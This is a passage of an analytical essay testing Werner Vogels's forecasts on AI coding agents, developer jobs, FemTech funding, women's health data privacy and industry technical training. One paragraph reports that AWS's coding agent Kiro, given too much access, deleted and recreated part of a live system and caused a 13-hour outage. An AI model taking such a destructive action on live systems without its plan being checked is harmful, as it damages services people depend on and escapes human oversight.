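Chen and Stratton (2026) found something close to this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records of about 700,000 workers at some 700 companies. They compared the change in output at companies that adopted AI tools with the change over the same period at companies that hadn't yet adopted them. The method assumes that output in the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. That is plausible here, since security and legal approval can delay a purchase for reasons unrelated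 to growth.

Chen and Stratton found that after companies adopted AI agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. Simpler coding assistants had much smaller effects. But the number of completed pieces of work that reached users rose only slightly. That rise could be due to chance, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. Chen and Stratton also tested whether each completed piece of work had become larger, which would have hidden a real gain, and found no sign of it.

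Their data end in March 2026, which may be too early for some companies. DORA, Google's research programme on how organisations deliver software, reported in May 2026 that productivity dips for one to three months after adoption before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). But CircleCI, which sells tools for testing and releasing software, analysed more than 22 million automated runs and found that most teams still weren't shipping faster in August, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* in its newsletter, Confident Commit (2026). Broken builds had become less of a problem since the start of the year, but activity on unfinished changes had grown by 40%. Teams describe the same pressure on reviewers in a report by the toolmaker JetBrains, covered in Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks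 in software delivery* (2026).

The evidence on quality is less favourable to Vogels than the evidence on speed. DORA's latest annual report, from September 2025, linked AI to higher throughput (teams delivered more changes), but "often at the cost of stability" (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). Unstable releases fail or need urgent repairs. The previous year, AI was linked to lower throughput as well, so there was some progress. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he expected speed to improve before stability.

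Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, has more recent figures on 22,000 developers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, reports that by May 2026 time spent on code reviews, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than individual output. The review deserves some caution because it wrongly describes METR's result for the returning developers as essentially unchanged.

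In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, AWS's coding agent, had deleted and recreated part of a live system the previous December, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically badly configured access controls, and that the interruption affected one service in one region. Both accounts can be true. Someone gave the agent too much access, and the agent then did something a careful engineer probably wouldn't have done. One incident can't show that AI makes AWS less reliable, but it is an example of the harm a coding agent can do when it acts quickly and nobody checks its plan.

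### "More work than ever"

Vogels expected developers to have more work because AI would free them from chores to do more creative projects. If he meant more jobs, the evidence is mixed, and it is worst for young people. The Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the American payroll company ADP. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had grown. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations.

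Sceptics have other explanations, including higher interest rates and technology companies that hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team compared workers within the same company so that a bad year for the whole company would not distort the result. This helps, but a company short of money might cut junior programmers first even without AI.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of AI agents on employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in companies' total staff, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. Jobs could also have fallen among the youngest workers while totals stayed stable. So Vogels's remark in September 2026 that there was "absolutely no evidence" of disappearing jobs is too strong. There is evidence of fewer jobs for young developers, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

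More developers are also working alone. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who are the only person in their organisation rose from about 4% to 10% in a year. Stack Overflow suggests that AI agents make it easier to work alone, but some of these people may have failed to find a job.

Vogels argues that AI helps junior developers because they can ask it the same question repeatedly without taking up a senior colleague's time. He told ITPro at an AWS event in London that this lets them understand large bodies of code much faster (*As a software developer, you naturally need to have a willingness*). That may be right for juniors who have a job, but it doesn't give companies a reason to hire them, and companies that don't hire juniors will later have fewer experienced people to review code.

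"More work than ever" is easier to defend as a claim about workload, though the extra work isn't quite what Vogels promised. Much of it is checking what AI has written. According to InfoQ, engineering leaders told Atlassian that they spend even more time than developers do managing and correcting AI output.

### The "renaissance developer" and the burden of checking

Vogels was right in 2023 that developers would still have to check AI's work. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that manual checks still determine what gets deployed. At Google DeepMind, about 88% of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute ("Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", Decrypt, October 2026).

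Checking was a central theme of his last re:Invent keynote, in December 2025. He described a "renaissance developer" who, like Leonardo da Vinci, is curious and knows about much more than one field. This developer also thinks in systems, communicates clearly and takes responsibility for what the tools produce. "The work is yours, not that of the tools," Vogels said, according to SiliconANGLE, and he called code review the control point where human judgement comes back in. He repeated the point to Nolan in July 2026, saying that a company can't tell its regulator that AI made a mistake.

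Vogels's rule assigns responsibility sensibly, but it adds to the work of reviewing code, which is already holding teams back. The car marketplace Motorway, one of whose engineers spoke at the London event, produces over a million lines of code a month with Kiro. Only a very large team could read that much code with the care Vogels asks for. Vogels told ITPro that some customers now have one LLM check another's output. This can reduce the load, although the second model may miss the same mistakes as the first, and he still insists that people verify the result.

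In All Things Distributed's *Tech predictions for 2026 and beyond* (2025), Vogels wrote that the coming era would put "AI in the human loop, not the other way around". This fits his 2023 description of AI as a collaborator that mostly explains, recommends and takes on chores while the developer does the creative work. Agents have gone beyond this at companies such as Anthropic, where they write nearly all the code and engineers increasingly direct and review it. Several agents can also work at once, and some can act on live systems, as Kiro did. Developers could reject a bad CodeWhisperer suggestion before it had any effect, but they may see only an agent's finished work, so much of their control has to come from deciding beforehand what the agent is allowed to access or change.

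## Did FemTech take off, and did technical education change?

Vogels's argument for FemTech is that as the stigma around periods and menopause fades, investors fund start-ups whose apps and devices collect data on women that medicine never had, and doctors use that data to make better diagnoses. In his post on All Things Distributed, he adds that American women spend more than $500 billion a year on care and that more than 70% of women get no treatment for menopause symptoms.

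Jill Biden, then First Lady, quoted the FemTech forecast at an AWS conference for non-profits and told the audience that women's health could be good for their bottom line (Biden, 2024).

Any step in the argument could happen without the next. Investors could fund apps that make nobody healthier, and treatment could improve because of a new drug unrelated to FemTech.

### Were women left out of research until 1993?

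Vogels wrongly writes that women in the US were not "even included in clinical research" until the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993. The claim has some historical basis, but the Nurses' Health Study enrolled more than 120,000 women in 1976, and surgeons were running randomised trials of breast cancer operations in the same decade.

The Act covers research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. It requires researchers to include women and members of minority groups unless they have a good reason not to, such as studying a disease that only men get. Cost is not an acceptable reason. Researchers must also design large late-stage trials to show whether a treatment works differently in women. The NIH had encouraged inclusion since 1986, but with little enforcement.

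A different policy covered drug companies' own trials. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of most early trials, which test safety and dosage. It dropped that advice in 1993. Gebreyes's *Why women’s health could be health care’s next boom* attributes the exclusion to worries about pregnancy and about hormonal changes affecting the results.

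Vogels could fairly have said that researchers often left women out of studies or didn't check whether the results applied to them. A famous trial of aspirin for preventing heart attacks enrolled 22,071 doctors, all men. The problem also persisted after the law was passed. According to Silicon Valley Bank, women have been under-represented even in trials for conditions where most patients are women.

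### The 197% rise in funding

A rise of 197% means that funding nearly tripled. Vogels doesn't say who calculated the figure, which companies it covers or when the year began, and it doesn't match the usual counts of venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for a stake:

- Speedinvest, an investment firm, put femtech funding at $2 billion in 2021 and $1 billion in 2022.
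- PitchBook, which sells data on private companies, reported lower totals in both 2022 and 2023 than in 2021.
- Deloitte counted $481 million in 2023 for health technology companies focused on women, which works out at about 5% more than in 2022.
- Stott, in *Femtech funding showing its resilience*, found a 30% fall in the six months to February 2023, compared with a year earlier.

The 197% may cover only the women-led start-ups that AWS works with, since it comes straight after a sentence about them in the post. It could also compare two short periods, since one deal can greatly change the total for such a small sector. For example, Kindbody, a fertility company, raised $191 million in a single round in May 2023.

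Either way, it's a misleading description of FemTech as a whole. Stott's figures would have supported a more modest version of the argument, because FemTech funding fell 30% while venture funding overall fell 59%.

### Funding since 2023

Investment in women's health rose from $823 million in 2023 to $1.1 billion in 2024, then fell to $478 million in 2025, according to a consistent Deloitte series reported in *Women’s Health Investment Poised For Rebound In 2026* (Webb, 2026). Vogels therefore looked right for a year, but by 2025 funding was 42% below its level in 2023, when he wrote. Gebreyes, of Deloitte, notes that overall health technology funding grew by nearly 30% in 2025, so a general shortage of money doesn't explain the fall.

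There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet. SVB's *Innovation in Women's Health* (2026) projects a rebound. Femtech Insider's *H1 2026* (2026) reports that Midi Health and Nourish each raised $100 million in the first half of the year.

Not everyone agrees that 2025 was a bad year. Fierce Healthcare's *Women’s health equity funding hits new high, drawing $1.55B in 2025* covers a report by W Group, a data company, that found a 41% rise to a record. The totals depend heavily on what people count as women's health:

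| Source | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, via Webb | Women's health investment | $1.1 billion | $478 million |
| W Group, via Fierce Healthcare | Disclosed sales of shares by women's health companies | $1.1 billion | $1.55 billion |
| SVB's 2026 report, via BioPharma Dive | Drugs, devices and health technology | $3.2 billion | About $2 billion |
| SVB's 2025 report, broad definition | The same, plus diseases that affect women differently or more often | $10.7 billion | Not covered |

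The last row comes from SVB (2025), whose narrower total for 2024 was $2.6 billion. A year later the bank put 2024 at $3.2 billion, so comparing figures from different editions can suggest growth that didn't occur.

W Group's and Deloitte's totals for FemTech investment agree for 2024 but differ by a factor of three for 2025. Part of the gap may come from how they treat cancer companies. W Group includes a company developing treatments for breast and ovarian cancer, and SVB reports that investment shifted in 2025 from health technology towards companies working mainly on breast cancer. But SVB also counts those companies and still found a large fall in investment, so W Group's figure looks like the outlier.

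The shift towards cancer matters for the forecast even if one accepts the higher totals, because Vogels was writing about wearables, home tests and online clinics. A new breast cancer drug may well do more good than another app, but it isn't what he meant by FemTech taking off. Health technology made up 54% of SVB's total in 2021 and 38% in 2024, and it fell sharply again in 2025.

The share of healthcare venture deals going to women's health also fell from 7.4% to 5.7% in 2025, according to BioPharma Dive, which quotes an investor complaining that AI start-ups are "sucking up a lot of the air in the room". The World Economic Forum's *Women's Health Investment Outlook* (2026) puts the sector's share of private healthcare investment at 6%.

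The news about exits, the sales and stock market listings through which investors get their money back, is more encouraging. Fourteen women's health start-ups went public in 2025, after none in 2024. Fortune (2026) covers a report arguing that the sector's record was always better than it looked, because analysts had classified many successful cancer and diagnostics companies under other sectors. Including those companies is fair when judging investors' returns, but it makes the sector look bigger in the past as well as now.

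### The companies Vogels named

Maven has done well. It raised $125 million in 2024 and relaunched a service sold directly to patients in the first half of 2026. Tia is still pursuing a model that combines primary care, gynaecology and mental health care.

Elvie, a British maker of wearable breast pumps, went into administration in March 2025, and its American competitor Willow bought the business. Embr Labs, whose wristband cools the skin to relieve hot flushes, remains far smaller than Maven. NextGen Jane does not appear to have started selling the "smart tampon" that Vogels expected to reveal markers of disease.

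Midi Health, the company that has grown most visibly, wasn't on Vogels's list. It treats women in midlife by video and reached a valuation of $1 billion in early 2026. Its growth fits his prediction about online care and menopause well. That growth depends less on new data than on persuading insurers to pay. Femtech Insider reports that 45 million women now have insurance that covers Midi's services, but this figure doesn't show how many it has treated.

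### Are women getting better care?

SVB cites unnamed studies in which specialised menopause care preserved bone density and improved quality of life. The bank does business with companies that sell such care, which is a reason to check the studies themselves.

Breast screening provides much firmer evidence, and it uses computer vision, one of the technologies Vogels named. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI picked out the scans that needed a second reader and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with 44% fewer readings in the AI group. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers discovered between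 screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. These were about 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial shows that AI is no worse by this measure.

Vogels deserves some credit for that result, but it comes from a public screening programme and is weak evidence about apps and wearables. The recent changes in menopause treatment also came largely from elsewhere. The FDA approved two hormone-free drugs for hot flushes, Veozah in 2023 and Lynkuet in 2025, and in November 2025 it announced that it was removing its most prominent warnings from many hormone treatments. Even a new drug may reach few women at first. Veozah started slowly, which BioPharma Dive attributes to weak demand and trouble getting insurers to pay.

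Endometriosis is a painful condition in which tissue like the womb lining grows elsewhere in the body. The charity Endometriosis UK reported in 2024 that diagnosis took an average of eight years and ten months, ten months longer than in 2020. Most of that wait came before Vogels's forecast, so the figure is a baseline for judging the forecast later. Endometriosis companies raised $57 million in 2025, by W Group's count, so the condition is at least getting more attention.

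Heart disease fits Vogels's prediction less well. Misdiagnosed heart attacks were one of his main examples of what medicine gets wrong about women, yet W Group found no investment in companies devoted to women's cardiovascular health. Larger heart companies may be working on the problem without being counted as women's health companies.

More data may also help less than Vogels expects. SVB points out that patient records contain the misdiagnoses that AI is supposed to prevent. Suppose a thousand women have endometriosis and doctors have recorded it in only 400. A model trained to predict the recorded diagnoses will learn that the other 600 are healthy, and adding ten times as many records from the same doctors would reinforce the mistake. Someone has to establish the right diagnosis by other means, which is slow and expensive. Hormone monitoring is at a similarly early stage. SPRIND, Germany's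 agency for breakthrough innovation, is running a €40 million programme that pays for a shared set of reference data, and companies are still working to validate their sensors.

Cost also limits access. In a Cleveland Clinic report covered by Femtech Insider, 45% of women said affording care was their biggest health concern. Online clinics that insurers pay for can help women who live far from a doctor, but not those without the right insurance.

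### Flo and the privacy of health data

Vogels writes that women will share data "seamlessly" with their clinicians, but doesn't consider who else might receive it. Flo Health, the maker of the period-tracking app Flo, for example, promised users that it would keep their health information private. It also built software from Facebook, Google and other companies into the app to see how people used it. That software sent those companies a record of users' actions, labeled with names Flo's developers had written. Some of these names, such as "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN", revealed what the user had entered.

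The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled with Flo in 2021. Flo admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it had to submit to an outside review and get users' consent before sharing their health information. Users also sued. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million. In August 2025, a California jury found that Meta had broken the state's privacy law by collecting the data without consent. Meta disputed the verdict.

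Despite the case, investors put $200 million into Flo in 2024, valuing it at more than $1 billion. America's main medical privacy law generally doesn't cover an app that a woman downloads for herself. Since the Supreme Court let states ban abortion in 2022, a record of a missed period could become evidence in a criminal case. Vogels treats women's health as a problem of missing data, but every device that collects more data adds to the privacy risk, and Flo's users were harmed by data they had already supplied.

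### Company training and the skilled trades

Vogels supported his education forecast by citing the 21 million people Amazon had already trained in technology, and he compared such training to how electricians learn.

Vogels's comparison with the skilled trades is generous. An apprentice electrician in the US typically spends four or five years taking classes and earning a wage under experienced workers, and can then qualify for a licence that other employers recognise. The AWS Cloud Institute, one of Vogels's examples, is an online course of about a year that students pay for. His other example, Amazon's Mechatronics and Robotics Apprenticeship, is much closer to a trade because it combines classes with about a year of paid work and prepares people to maintain warehouse machinery.

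Amazon reported in July 2024 that its free cloud training had reached 31 million people, passing a target of 29 million a year early. Its pledge to train two million people in AI came with AWS research suggesting that AI skills could raise salaries by up to 47%, according to Mi3's *AWS Re:invent 2023* (2023). But these targets count everyone who takes even a short introductory course, so Amazon can meet them without anyone changing jobs. Amazon does not appear to have published how many people have completed the Cloud Institute or found technical work afterwards, which would show whether the institute offers a real alternative to a degree.

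Apprenticeships have grown slowly. The US had about 640,000 registered apprentices in the 2023 fiscal year and about 680,000 in 2024, with construction the largest industry. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan for more than a million new apprentices a year. Vogels also mentions degree apprenticeships, which are popular in Britain. Employers help shape these, but the apprentice still attends a university and earns a degree, so their growth is weak evidence that people can do without one.

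Employers would also have to hire people who trained this way. Many have announced that they no longer require degrees, with little effect on whom they hire. In *Skills-Based Hiring*, Sigelman, Fuller and Martin (2024) studied jobs from which American employers had removed the requirement. The share of new hires without a degree in those jobs rose by only about 3.5 percentage points, and because few jobs had changed, the policy affected fewer than one in 700 hires across the economy. About 45% of the companies changed their advertisements without meaningfully changing whom they hired. Most of this happened before Vogels's forecast, so he may have been describing a trend in what companies announced.

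### Where did the computer science students go?

US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in fall 2026 and by 18% over two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse data cited in "Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs" (Business Standard, October 2026). Those figures imply a fall of about 7% in the first year, so the decline sped up. Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the two years.

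Vogels predicted that students would question the value of a degree, but the fall in computing enrolment supports him only if the students who stayed away from computing went into industry training instead. Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly, which suggests that most of them chose another subject. This isn't proof, because computing is a small enough part of the total that a few tens of thousands of people could have skipped university without a visible effect.

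Other evidence also suggests that students are not moving into industry training. In December 2024 the education company 2U announced that it was closing the coding boot camps it ran with dozens of universities. If students are avoiding computer science because they have heard that AI is taking junior programming jobs, as press coverage suggests, a course that leads to the same jobs will not attract them either. Another explanation for the graduate figures is that American master's programmes in computing rely heavily on students from abroad. The number of new international students at US universities fell by 17% in fall 2025, according to the Institute of International Education, amid visa delays and restrictions.

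Enrolment figures omit people who already have jobs, and Vogels's idea of lifelong learning applies to them as much as to school leavers. In its advice to start-ups, AWS applied the forecast to parents returning to work, former soldiers, and refugees taking technical classes at the ReDI School in Berlin. For many of them the alternative was probably no technical training at all. Industry courses could be helping these people a lot while universities lose computer science students for unrelated reasons. Confirming this would require tracking learners into work, and Amazon's totals don't cover what happens after the course.
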